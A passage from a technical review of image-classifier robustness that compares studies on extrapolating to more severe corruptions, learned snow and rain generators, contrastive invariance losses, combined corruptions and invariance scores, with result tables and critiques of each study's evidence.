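$$A_{\text{model}}(\text{mild}) - A_{\text{model}}(\text{severe}) = \big[A_{\text{spec}}(\text{mild}) - A_{\text{spec}}(\text{severe})\big] + \big[\text{gap}(\text{severe}) - \text{gap}(\text{mild})\big].$$

The first bracket estimates the lost information and the second the failure to extrapolate.

### Noisy digits

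Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, trained networks on handwritten digits, both clean and with faint Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08), then tested them at ten noise levels up to σ = 0.8. The table gives percent accuracy at three neighbouring levels, averaged over the three of 20 networks that did best at σ = 0.32.

| Network and training | σ = 0.32 | σ = 0.40 | σ = 0.48 |
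|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, a form of Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, a form of Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

The table has no specialists, but any network's score gives a lower bound on how much information the images still contain. At σ = 0.48, the small network scored 43 points higher with Mixup than with ordinary training, so most of the fall from 77.8% to 26.5% was due to failed extrapolation. Choosing the networks by their scores at σ = 0.32 probably exaggerates the falls a little, since some of them were lucky at that level. Mixup did not help every network, and it made the ResNet-50 worse.

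Training on severe corruption does not always make a model robust to milder levels of the same corruption. It did for noise, but with rotated digits, adding only the strongest rotations to the clean images could reduce accuracy on slight rotations. On CIFAR-10 images altered to look like photographs taken in poor light, training on clean images and the darkest ones lowered accuracy at mild levels and even on the clean images.

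### Learning to generate bad weather

Noise is easy to strengthen because one number in its formula sets the strength. Snow on a street sign has no such formula. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore trained a generator to produce it, and then trained classifiers on the generator's output. The generator G(x, z) takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, the *nuisance code*, and returns the same scene under different conditions. It works as follows:

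1. Collect two sets of unlabelled images, such as signs in clear weather and signs in snow. They need not show the same signs.
2. Train an encoder to split each image into its content and its nuisance code, and a decoder to rebuild an image from the two. A further network tries to tell generated snowy images from real ones, which forces the decoder to make convincing snow.
3. Take the content of a clear image, draw a new code z, and decode. Different codes give different snow.

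The code had two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones. The classifier then trains on the clean images together with generated versions chosen to be difficult:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in Z_\rho} \ell(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y)\Big].$$

This is adversarial training that searches over weather instead of pixel changes. Z_ρ is the set of allowed codes, and ρ bounds their size. Finding the maximum is too slow, so Robey and colleagues tried three faster methods. The simplest, *model-based data augmentation*, skips the search and trains on random draws of z. *Model-based robust training* draws several codes at random and keeps those with the highest loss. *Model-based adversarial training* starts from z = 0 and repeatedly adjusts z in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

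A hand-written fog generator illustrates both searches. It computes G(x, z) = (1 − z)x + z, with z between 0 and ρ, so a larger z blends the picture further towards white. A pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.44 at z = 0.3 and 0.84 at z = 0.8. Random search needs only the loss at each point, so it might try z = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 and keep the one that gives the classifier the highest loss. Gradient search needs a differentiable generator. It starts at z = 0 and increases z for as long as this raises the loss. If a step goes past ρ, the program resets z to ρ. Gradient search can reach ρ quickly, but it follows a single path and may miss a harder image elsewhere.

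In this example, ρ is the thickest fog allowed in training. With a learned generator, ρ is less closely tied to severity, because a larger code may not mean heavier snow. Robey and colleagues kept every number in the code between −1 and 1 in all their experiments, and controlled severity through the images the generator learned from.

A longer search was not reliably better. On photographs of house numbers with altered brightness, gradient search gave 81.9% accuracy with one step and 75.7% with ten. Random search improved slightly, from 81.2% with one draw to 82.6% with ten. The random search is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the total loss over a batch of images and so can discard a very hard version of one image if the others in that draw were easy.

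### From mild weather to severe

Robey and colleagues did train on mild conditions and test on severe ones. They used CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with conditions such as snow and haze at five levels, where level 0 is clear. The generator learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2. The classifier then trained on labelled level-0 images and their generated versions, using random search with ten draws. An ordinary network trained on real labelled images from both levels. The table gives percent accuracy for the ordinary network, then for the one trained with the generator.

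| Condition | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5 / 88.0 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 60.9 / 70.7 |
| Haze | 55.2 / 83.9 | 54.0 / 79.1 | 47.5 / 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 87.9 / 90.5 | 85.1 / 89.6 | 78.8 / 89.4 |
| Rain | 72.7 / 80.7 | 71.7 / 78.7 | 66.9 / 74.8 |

The generator helped in all twelve comparisons, even though the ordinary network had labels for the level-2 images. Robey and colleagues say its advantage grows with severity, which is true for snow and loss of colour but not for rain or haze. For rain, the advantage was about eight points at both level 3 and level 5, and for haze it shrank from 29 points to 23.

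It is not obvious why imitations of level-2 snow prepare a network for level 5 better than real level-2 snow does. Some codes may produce heavier snow than any in the level-2 images, and random search would favour them, but the study did not measure the severity of the generated images. It also did not train specialists at levels 3 to 5, so the remaining gaps are unknown.

A generator trained on one dataset can also improve accuracy on another. One that learned snow from ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on snowy traffic signs from 52.0% to 62.2% with random draws, while one that learned from the traffic signs themselves raised it to 74.5%. This shows transfer only between datasets, since the corruption type stayed the same.

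### *From Snow to Rain*

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the same three methods on CURE-TSR more closely. They trained a small network on 19,610 clear images of 14 kinds of sign, pairing each image with a generated version, and tested it on 3,334 images at each of the five levels of snow and rain. They trained one variant of each method at severity 2 and another at severity 5. They say that ρ controls severity but do not explain how its values correspond to those two levels.

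The table shows accuracy at level 5, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | below 70 | 57.9 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Random draws, severity 5 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Random search, severity 5 | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Gradient search, severity 5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Random draws, severity 2 | – | 66.1 |
| Gradient search, severity 2 | – | 70.2 |

On snow, as expected, networks trained with random search at severity 5 beat those trained at severity 2 by only two to three points when tested at severity 5. If the severity-5 networks are close to the best achievable performance, failure to extrapolate explains little of the drop at severity 5, and most of it comes from signs being hard to see.

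Rain showed the opposite pattern. With gradient search, training at severity 2 gave 70.2% at level 5, while training at severity 5 gave 62.8%. Using the second network as the specialist would give a gap of −7 points, so its result can't be treated as a ceiling. Training on random draws at severity 5 beat clear-weather training by barely a point. Severity-5 training may have done poorly because the generator sometimes erased the sign in severe rain, so the classifier learned from images that no longer matched their labels. A true specialist would have trained on real level-5 images, which the study doesn't have.

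This also weakens the paper's general conclusion that training at severity 5 improves robustness to extreme conditions, which held for snow but not for rain.

Networks were also overconfident at high severity. The study measured *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. In level-5 snow, the error was above 30% for networks trained in clear weather and about 20% for the generator methods.

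Despite its title, the study reports no test of a snow-trained network on rain or the reverse. Its only evidence on unseen weather comes from AugMix, which has no snow or rain operation and did much worse on rain than training on clear images alone. *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that helps explain this. Networks were trained on dark images of house numbers and tested on bright ones, and AugMix was given the same brightness operation used in the test. On the brightest images, AugMix scored 82.6%, gradient search with a learned generator 80.3%, and ordinary training 44.3%. A learned generator evidently has no advantage when a simple formula can produce the corruption. It is useful for snow and rain because AugMix has no operation like them.

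### A contrastive encoder under stronger distortion

Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, tested how a contrastively trained network handles higher severities of a corruption. They started with two copies of CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI had trained on web images and their captions. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and receives clean images, while the other, the student, receives distorted versions and learns to reproduce the teacher's representations. The contrastive loss has the form given in the first section, but the anchor is the student's representation of a distorted image, the positive is the teacher's representation of the clean original, and the negatives are the teacher's representations of other clean images. The student's weights are then frozen, and a linear classifier learns 100 ImageNet categories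 from its representations of distorted images. The baseline was a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same distortions with labels.

The student outperformed the baseline on all eight distortions when training and test strength matched. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the student scored 76.2% and the baseline 71.4%. With 90% of the pixels blacked out, they scored 83.0% and 74.1%. A linear classifier on unmodified CLIP reached only 7.7% at σ = 0.5, even though it was trained on noisy images.

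*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust image representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. That may be fair for some corruption types, but the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38, and networks trained for even heavier noise still classified more than 70% of images correctly, though among only 100 categories.

Ravula and colleagues then trained both networks on noise between σ = 0.1 and 0.3 and tested them on stronger noise. The baseline scored 72.3% at σ = 0.35 and 61.1% at σ = 0.5. Baselines trained and tested at a single noise level scored 75.8% at σ = 0.3 and 71.4% at σ = 0.5. If the baseline trained on the whole range matches the single-level one at σ = 0.3, the harder images explain about 4 points of the fall from 75.8% to 61.1%, and failed extrapolation explains about 10. When the baseline's pretraining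 covered only the 100 categories, the gap between the single-level and range-trained networks at σ = 0.5 was larger, at 15 points.

The student stayed ahead of the baseline as the noise increased. Ravula and colleagues plot its scores but do not list them, and a higher curve does not by itself mean better extrapolation. The student was already about five points ahead when both networks had trained at σ = 0.5, so its score could drop as much as the baseline's and still be higher.

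Accuracy fell more abruptly with missing pixels. The baseline, trained with 50% to 95% of pixels blacked out, scored 56.8% with 96% missing, 11.0% with 98% and 2.0% with 99%. Some of the objects may well still be recognisable with 98% missing, because about 1,000 pixels remain, roughly as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image. But scattered pixels are harder to read than a small complete picture, and there are no specialists at these levels to settle the question.

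Accuracy can also fall when the noise is milder than in training. The baseline trained on σ = 0.1 to 0.3 scored 81.0% at σ = 0.08 but 77.9% at σ = 0.02, where the images were nearly clean. This resembles the σ-overfitting that Kireev and colleagues described. The student's accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 86.4% over the same range.

The student generalised less well to new types of corruption. Ravula and colleagues trained another student on blur and Gaussian noise, applying each with probability 0.8, and tested it on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. It was more accurate than a ResNet-101 fine-tuned on clean images on only six (four kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation). It scored 54.2% on fog, against the ResNet's 67.6%, and 43.7% on contrast, against 58.6%. They attribute the deficit to the difficulty of matching the teacher's representations under a new type of distortion. But only 4%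 of the student's training images had neither blur nor noise, and it also trailed by 13 points on altered brightness, one of the mildest corruptions. Some of the deficit may therefore come from a shortage of clean images.

### Why severity levels do not match

Severity levels are not calibrated across corruption types. So if a model trained on mild noise fails on severe fog, we can't tell from the level numbers how much of the failure comes from the new corruption type and how much from the higher severity.

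In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each severity level of the ImageNet-C corruptions changes a photograph. One of their measures, PSNR, depends on the average squared change in the pixels, and a drop of 10 decibels means that this average is ten times larger. Another, LPIPS, compares the original and corrupted images using features from a trained network, and higher values mean a bigger difference.

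| Corruption at severity 3 | PSNR (lower = more change) | LPIPS (higher = more change) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.29 |

Fog at severity 3 is about 28 times as strong as JPEG compression at severity 3 when measured by squared pixel change. When measured by LPIPS, the two are nearly equal and noise is far stronger than either. Neither measure suits every purpose, and Becker and colleagues warn that neither predicts how hard an image is to classify. *SwordBench* found that CLIP's accuracy drops noticeably from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise, although the two have almost the same PSNR at severity 3.

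The numbers can mislead even within one type. For elastic distortion, LPIPS is 0.42 and 0.51 at severities 1 and 2, then drops to 0.21 at severity 3. A network trained on the first two levels and tested on the third would, by this measure, face a milder distortion. (The intensity levels of LAION-C, a later test set, come up in a later section.)

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that an augmentation method called PRIME beat DeepAugment on ImageNet-C by 3.4 points at severity 4 and 5.5 at severity 5. This shows a benefit on heavily corrupted images but provides little evidence about extrapolation, because PRIME did not train on mild versions of the same corruptions. The gain may also be larger at severity 5 because there are more errors to remove.

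### An experiment with all four conditions

No published study appears to report all four test conditions from the start of this report for the same trained network. Ravula and colleagues come closest, but they tested higher severity and unseen types on students with different training, and they averaged the unseen-type results over all five severity levels. Robey and colleagues varied severity within one type. Yin and colleagues varied the type at matched severity in their all-but-one experiments.

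The missing experiment would need few new ideas. Researchers would first train specialists at many strengths of, say, noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast. They would then choose a mild and a severe strength for each type, so that every mild specialist scores about 85% and every severe one about 65%. At each level, the four corruptions would then match in how much information they leave that the network can extract. Next, researchers would train one network per corruption on clean images and the mild version only, and test it on both strengths of all four types. They would repeat this with a contrastive loss, using the same images and amount of training.

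Suppose that a network trained on mild noise had these gaps to the specialists:

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (seen) | 0 | 10 |
| Fog (unseen) | 15 | 40 |

If the two changes added up, the gap on severe fog would be 10 + 15 = 25 points. The other 15 of the 40 points would be an interaction, meaning the new type does more harm when it is also severe. If a study reported only the 40-point gap, readers could not tell this network from one that extrapolates perfectly on noise and fails on fog at any strength.

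## Contrastive training on pairs of corrupted images

Most of the networks described so far were trained on corrupted images with an ordinary classification loss. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues tested whether adding a contrastive loss, which rewards invariance, helps a network handle corruptions it wasn't trained on. They trained networks on clean images and six single corruptions, then tested them on 160 combinations of the six. The contrastive loss improved accuracy on the combinations only slightly.

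### Six corruptions and 160 combinations

The six corruptions were a change in contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, rotation by 90° and a swirl, each at one fixed strength. Inversion and rotation are fully reversible, while blur and noise destroy information.

A combination applies several corruptions one after another, and the order affects the result. Blurring smooths noise that is already in the image, but not noise added afterwards. There are too many orderings to test every one, so Mason and colleagues took a balanced sample.

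| Corruptions combined | Possible orderings | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 360 | 30 |
| 5 | 720 | 30 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 |

The experiment used a different network for each of three datasets: EMNIST (47 kinds of handwritten character), CIFAR-10, and FaceScrub (photographs of 388 people). Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time on EMNIST, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on FaceScrub.

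### Ordinary, contrastive and modular training

The ordinary approach was plain data augmentation, in which one network learned to classify the clean version and all six corrupted versions of every training image.

The contrastive approach used the same images and classification loss, and added a contrastive loss between versions. Each batch held all seven versions of about 37 images. If z_r^(i) is the network's representation of image i under corruption r, the loss for versions r and s of that image is

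$$\ell_{r,s}^{(i)} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_r^{(i)}, z_s^{(i)})/\tau)}{\sum_{d}\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_r^{(i)}, z_d^{(k)})/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and d runs over the seven versions of every other image k. Each version therefore has six positives. The denominator contains only other images, so the reward for making two versions more alike does not fade once they are already close. With the temperature τ = 0.15 used here, raising their similarity by 0.1 always lowers the loss by 0.67. The loss also acts on the very layer that the classifier reads, whereas Khosla and colleagues applied theirs to an extra network that they later discarded.

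Exact pairing makes this setup close to a best case for learning invariance. In most practical problems, the clear and snowy photographs show different objects, so training can only make the two sets of representations similar overall. Suppose a network maps clean dogs to 1 and clean cars to 2, but noisy dogs to 2 and noisy cars to 1. With equal numbers of each, the clean and noisy sets match perfectly, yet every noisy dog has the same representation as a clean car. Pairing rules this out because the loss compares each dog image with its own noisy copy. On the two photographic datasets, Mason and colleagues also gave all versions of an image the same random crop and flip, so that only the corruption differed.

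The modular approach corrects each corruption separately:

1. Train a network on clean images and freeze its weights.
2. For each corruption, insert a module (a few extra layers) between two layers of the frozen network. Train the module to turn the representation of a corrupted image into that of its clean original, using the contrastive and classification losses.
3. Try every possible position for five epochs, and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out images with that corruption.
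4. At test time, insert the modules for all the corruptions present in the image.

The contrastive network and the modules are both trained for invariance, using paired images and a contrastive loss. The contrastive network has to align all seven versions with one set of weights, while each module only has to align one corruption with clean images.

### Accuracy on the combinations

On single corruptions, all three approaches came close to the ceiling, which Mason and colleagues define as the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell as the number of corruptions grew. The ordinary and contrastive networks scored far above chance on two corruptions and fairly well on three, but rarely beat chance on five or six.

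The contrastive loss helped most on CIFAR-10, but the improvement there was still small. The modules had the highest average accuracy for every number of corruptions on all three datasets, except for pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where the contrastive network's was slightly higher.

Mason and colleagues did not train specialists on the combinations, so we can't say how much of the decline comes from lost information. But neither the ordinary nor the contrastive network reached the ceiling on any pair of corruptions, including the reversible ones. An inverted and rotated photograph contains all the information in the original, so the shortfall on that pair must be a failure to generalise.

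They also tried restoring the image with a chain of networks, each of which turns one kind of corrupted image back into a clean one. The chain did fairly poorly on two or three corruptions but often beat every other method on larger numbers. Some of the most heavily corrupted images evidently still contained usable information that the other methods failed to extract.

The modules' lead should be discounted somewhat, because they must be told which corruptions an image contains. The lead also varied between training runs. The main results come from one run per dataset, which Mason and colleagues chose from three as the most instructive. In another run, the modules did better on CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions but much worse on FaceScrub. Mason and colleagues attribute the variation to the choice of module position, since positions that work about equally well for single corruptions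 can differ greatly on combinations.

### Two invariance scores

To find out whether invariance explained these results, Mason and colleagues scored each neuron in the layer before the classifier. They averaged its activity for every category under every relevant corruption, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and picked the category to which the neuron responded most. Let a_c be its average activity for that category under c, where c is either "clean" or one of the corruptions in the combination, and let a_comb be its activity under the whole combination. The *elemental invariance score* and the *composition invariance score* are

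$$I_{\text{elem}} = 1 - \big(\max_c a_c - \min_c a_c\big), \qquad I_{\text{comp}} = 1 - \min_c |a_c - a_{\text{comb}}|.$$

The elemental score is high if the neuron responds similarly to clean images and to images with each single corruption. The composition score is high if its response to the combination matches its response to at least one of them, which should be enough for the classifier to recognise the object.

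In their worked example, a CIFAR-10 neuron has an activity of 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 with changed contrast, 0.955 with blur and 0.638 with both. Its elemental score is 1 − (1.000 − 0.955) = 0.955. Blur is the closest match to the combination, so the neuron's composition score is 1 − (0.955 − 0.638) = 0.683. The neuron is almost invariant to each corruption alone but much less invariant to both together. A network's score is the median over its neurons.

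Mason and colleagues then compared the scores across combinations. On EMNIST, elemental invariance had no meaningful correlation with accuracy. On some combinations, the modules had low elemental invariance but higher accuracy than the other two approaches achieved on any combination. Composition invariance rose strongly with accuracy, as expected, because the networks classify single corruptions well and so should also do well on a combination that they represent like a single corruption. But elemental invariance was at best weakly related to composition invariance, and for the EMNIST modules the relation was negative. The results were broadly similar for the other datasets and training runs, with two exceptions. The negative relation for the modules appeared only on EMNIST. On CIFAR-10, elemental invariance correlated with accuracy after ordinary training, but the correlation disappeared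 when the contrastive loss made the network slightly more invariant.

These correlations are weaker evidence against invariance than they may seem. Each data point is a combination, so the correlations show whether one network does better on the combinations whose parts it represents similarly. They don't show what would happen if the whole network became more invariant, and they may also reflect that some combinations are harder than others.

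Comparing ordinary with contrastive training addresses that question more directly, but the contrastive loss raised elemental invariance only slightly. Mason and colleagues suggest this is because they chose the weight of the loss based on accuracy on the training corruptions, which a heavy weight reduces. The gain in accuracy may therefore be small because the gain in invariance was small.

### Why invariance to single corruptions may not combine

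Perfect invariance would carry over to combinations. If g(t(x)) = g(x) holds for every image x and for both t₁ and t₂, then

$$g(t_1(t_2(x))) = g(t_2(x)) = g(x).$$

The first equality applies t₁ to an image that t₂ has already corrupted. Each training image has at most one corruption, so a network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss without satisfying this equality.

For example, suppose a neuron's activity is the larger of two signals, one from fine edges and one from colour. Blur removes the edge signal and inversion removes the colour signal. If each intact signal is 1, the neuron's activity is 1 on clean, blurred and inverted images, and its elemental score is a perfect 1. An image that is both blurred and inverted has neither signal, so the neuron's activity and composition score are both 0. A module that restored edges and another that restored colours might together recover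 both signals, although neither would have trained on an image with two corruptions.

A combination of known corruptions is an easier test than a new corruption type, because the network was trained on each corruption in the combination. Poor results on combinations give little reason to expect better results on new types, but they don't directly measure transfer to new types.

### Separating the loss from the corrupted images

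Other image studies also compare training on transformed images with and without an added invariance loss. In one of them, *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the loss came closer to making the network fully invariant. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained networks on original images and one transformed version of each, such as a copy rotated by 60°, and tested them on those versions and others of the same type, such as rotations by 15°, 30° and 45°. Their preferred loss is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two versions, just before the outputs are converted to probabilities. It uses no negatives, so only the classification loss prevents the network from giving every image the same output.

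The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. An image counts as correct in the worst-case column only if the network classifies every version of it correctly. The invariance score is the percentage of each version's nearest neighbours, among images of the same category, that are versions of the same original.

| Transformation | Training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
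| Low-pass filter | clean only | 88.5 | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| | + transformed images | 86.3 | 76.5 | 94.1 |
| | + invariance loss | 82.0 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Rotation | clean only | 88.5 | 15.3 | 47.3 |
| | + transformed images | 81.1 | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| | + invariance loss | 78.1 | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| Contrast and inversion | clean only | 88.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| | + transformed images | 85.2 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
| | + invariance loss | 86.9 | 83.4 | 71.3 |

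Adding transformed images raised worst-case accuracy by 23 to 38 points, and the loss added another 2 to 6. This second gain may slightly overstate the loss's benefit, because the researchers tried eight weights for the loss and reported the one with the highest worst-case accuracy. With the low-pass filter, the loss raised the invariance score to 100 but lowered clean accuracy by four points.

The same experiments on handwritten digits show again that a network can be robust without being invariant. Training with rotated digits alone gave a worst-case accuracy of 93.6% and an invariance score of 58.3. With a loss based on cosine similarity, worst-case accuracy was 93.5%, but the invariance score was only 29.1.

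*Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, November 2026) found an even smaller effect on corruptions seen in training. It studied how to sort unlabelled images into known and new categories when some are corrupted. In the main test, a quarter of the unlabelled CIFAR-100 images had Gaussian noise at severity 5, and an existing method correctly sorted 2.6% of the noisy images from known categories. Adding noisy copies of the labelled training images raised this to 61.0%. Adding the same copies without their labels raised it only to 28.7%, so most of the benefit depended on the labels.

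The full method also has a loss that pulls each corrupted copy towards its clean original. On noise and three kinds of blur, adding this loss changed accuracy on corrupted images from known categories by at most half a point. On new categories, it raised accuracy by 2.8 to 6.9 points for three of the corruptions and lowered it by 3.2 points for motion blur. Each result is from a single training run. The loss applies only to pairs whose cosine similarity is below 0.5. In the runs with defocus and motion blur, nearly every pair was above that by the end of training, so these results are weak evidence of what a stricter loss would do.

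The choice of corrupted copies mattered far more. The full method scored 58.5% on noisy images from known categories when trained with noisy copies at severity 5, but only 2.3% with copies at severity 1 and 0.0% with blurred copies. It scored 48.0% when each copy had one of 18 corruption types picked at random, all at severity 5. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that a small share of similar examples is enough.

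Results from tasks other than classification are mixed. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests networks that outline camouflaged animals and other hidden objects, scoring the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. Removing the corrupted training images lowered the score on corrupted images by 0.041, while removing two additional losses, one of which rewards consistent predictions, lowered it by 0.013. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025), on matching the same parts of objects across photographs, found that a consistency loss improved robustness beyond a variant of AugMix. In image classification, by contrast, Siedel and colleagues saw no reliable benefit from AugMix's consistency loss.

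### An invariance loss on 3D shapes

None of these comparisons breaks down the effect of the loss across many unseen corruption types. The closest parallel comes from 3D shapes. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, a paper released in November 2026, studied networks that classify point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. They trained ten kinds of network with and without the loss

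$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{k} \big(1 - \cos(z(x), z(T_k(x)))\big),$$

where z is the representation, λ is 0.5, and the three changes T_k are rotation, noise in the points' positions, and occlusion, which removes the points hidden from one viewpoint. Like the squared-distance loss, this has no negatives.

They tested the networks on ModelNet40-C, a set of 15 corruption types at five severities that other researchers had designed. In a control experiment, they used the same three changes for ordinary data augmentation, with about the same number of altered shapes but without the invariance loss. The table shows selected results, averaged over the ten networks, with changes in percentage points.

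| Test corruption | Similar change in training? | Ordinary accuracy | Augmentation only | Invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (surfaces missing from a laser scan) | yes | 36.4% | +17.0 | +13.4 |
| Occlusion | yes | 43.4% | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | yes | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Rotation | yes | 82.0% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Added background points | no | 29.9% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Impulse noise | no | 69.6% | +4.3 | +5.8 |
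| Shear | no | 79.4% | −5.6 | −1.1 |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that training helps with a corruption only if the corruption resembles a change used in training and the ordinary network does badly on it. Lidar and occlusion meet both conditions and had by far the largest gains. Gaussian noise and rotation also resemble training changes, but the ordinary network did less badly on them, so there was less to improve. It did badly on added background points, but these resemble no training change, and accuracy on them did not improve.

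The rule fits most of the 15 types, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because background points are the only type that is both unfamiliar and very hard for ordinary networks. Impulse noise is a partial exception to the rule, with a gain of almost six points. Chowdhury and colleagues class it as unlike the training changes, but it may well have something in common with the noise used in training.

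For lidar and occlusion, the invariance loss helped by a similar amount, between 9 and 15 points, at all five severities. The networks made more errors at the highest severity, but the gains did not grow to match.

The gains on missing surfaces come from the altered shapes, since they were at least as large in the control, which left out the loss. The loss seems to limit the damage elsewhere. Augmentation alone lowered accuracy by between five and six points on rotation, shear and three kinds of distortion, while training with the loss lowered it by no more than 1.3 points. Average accuracy over all 15 types was 72.1% for ordinary training, 72.1% for augmentation alone and 74.0% with the loss.

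One of the ten networks, RISurConv, trained badly in both conditions, which lowers those averages. Without it, the averages are 72.4%, 74.2% and 75.4%, and the advantage of the loss over augmentation alone shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.2. The control had only one training run per network. For three of the ten networks, the control was more accurate than training with the loss.

Besides lacking the invariance loss, the control trains the classifier on labelled altered shapes, whereas the formula above applies the classification loss only to x, the shape before the three changes. The damage under augmentation alone might therefore come from training the classifier on heavily altered shapes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train networks on labelled altered shapes with the invariance loss added, as Mason and colleagues did for images.

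Chowdhury and colleagues also varied the weight of the loss, λ, on three of the networks. As λ rose from 0.1 to 2, the networks' representations became steadily less sensitive to noise. At λ = 2, PointNet++ was almost insensitive to noise, but its accuracy on clean shapes fell to 47.3%, while the other two networks stayed near 90%. A heavy weight can thus produce the invariance that Mason and colleagues' networks lacked, but it sometimes lowers accuracy too far for the network to be useful.

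Five of the ten networks are designed so that rotating a shape does not change its representation. Three of these describe each point relative to its neighbours, and before training with the invariance loss they were among the networks most sensitive to noise on four of five datasets. Strong noise reduced the similarity between representations by 0.45 to 0.54 in these three, compared with 0.11 in DGCNN, an ordinary network. This sensitivity is at least partly reversible, since the accuracy of RIConv++, one of the three, rose by 16 points on noisy shapes when it was trained with the invariance loss.

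## Whether invariance to one transformation brings invariance to others

Learning to ignore one transformation usually makes a network more invariant only to that transformation and similar ones. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a network can be robust without being invariant, so several studies have compared the representations directly.

### A score for sensitivity

In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) measured how far a transformation moves an image's representation, relative to the usual distance between images. For a network g, a set of transformations T and a set of objects O, their *sensitivity score* is

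$$\text{sens}(g\,|\,T,O) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x_1)-g(x_2)\|\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x)-g(x')\|\big]}.$$

Here x₁ and x₂ show the same object on the same background, each transformed by its own random draw from T, while x and x′ are two random images from the dataset. A lower score means more invariance. If two differently rotated copies of a sock are 2 units apart on average and two random images are 5 units apart, the score is 2/5 = 0.4.

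Without the division, a network could score well just by giving all images similar representations. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, a 2022 study of invariance measures, notes that even an untrained network can make invariant predictions through such insensitivity. Shrinking every distance tenfold doesn't change the sensitivity score, since 0.2/0.5 is also 0.4. The score also covers a whole layer at once, unlike the per-neuron scores of Mason and colleagues.

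### Eighteen networks, one transformation each

Speicher and colleagues pasted photographs of 61 objects, such as a banana or a sock, onto nature scenes drawn from a set of 867. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels. Every class used a single object photograph, so only the transformation could change how the object looked.

They used 18 types of transformation, six in each of three groups:

- **Geometric:** shifting, rotation, scaling, shear, and vertical and horizontal flips.
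- **Colour and tone:** hue, brightness, greyscale, posterising (which leaves very few colour levels), inversion and sharpening.
- **Corruption:** blur, noise, pixelation, elastic distortion, erasing part of the object, and contrast.

For each of the 18 types of transformation, they trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 30 objects under that transformation alone, then measured its sensitivity to all 18. They also trained networks on untransformed objects as a baseline. The table gives average scores over ten repetitions with different objects and starting weights.

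| Test images | Trained transformation | Other transformations | Baseline networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from training | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

For objects used in training, sensitivity to the trained transformation was about a third of the baseline. Sensitivity to the other transformations was 0.40, nearly the same as the 0.39 for networks trained without transformations. Three other architectures, including a vision transformer, gave the same result, with differences of no more than 0.02.

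On CIFAR-10, the trained networks were more sensitive to other transformations than the baseline (0.50 against 0.44). The difference is probably due to chance rather than to any damage from learning one invariance. The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 are about 0.2, and in the other three architectures the two figures differ by at most 0.01.

An average over 17 other transformations can hide gains on a few of them. If a network became as invariant to two of them as to the one it was trained on, bringing both from 0.39 to 0.14, the average would fall by only 0.03. The result therefore rules out a broad gain in invariance, but not gains on a few related transformations.

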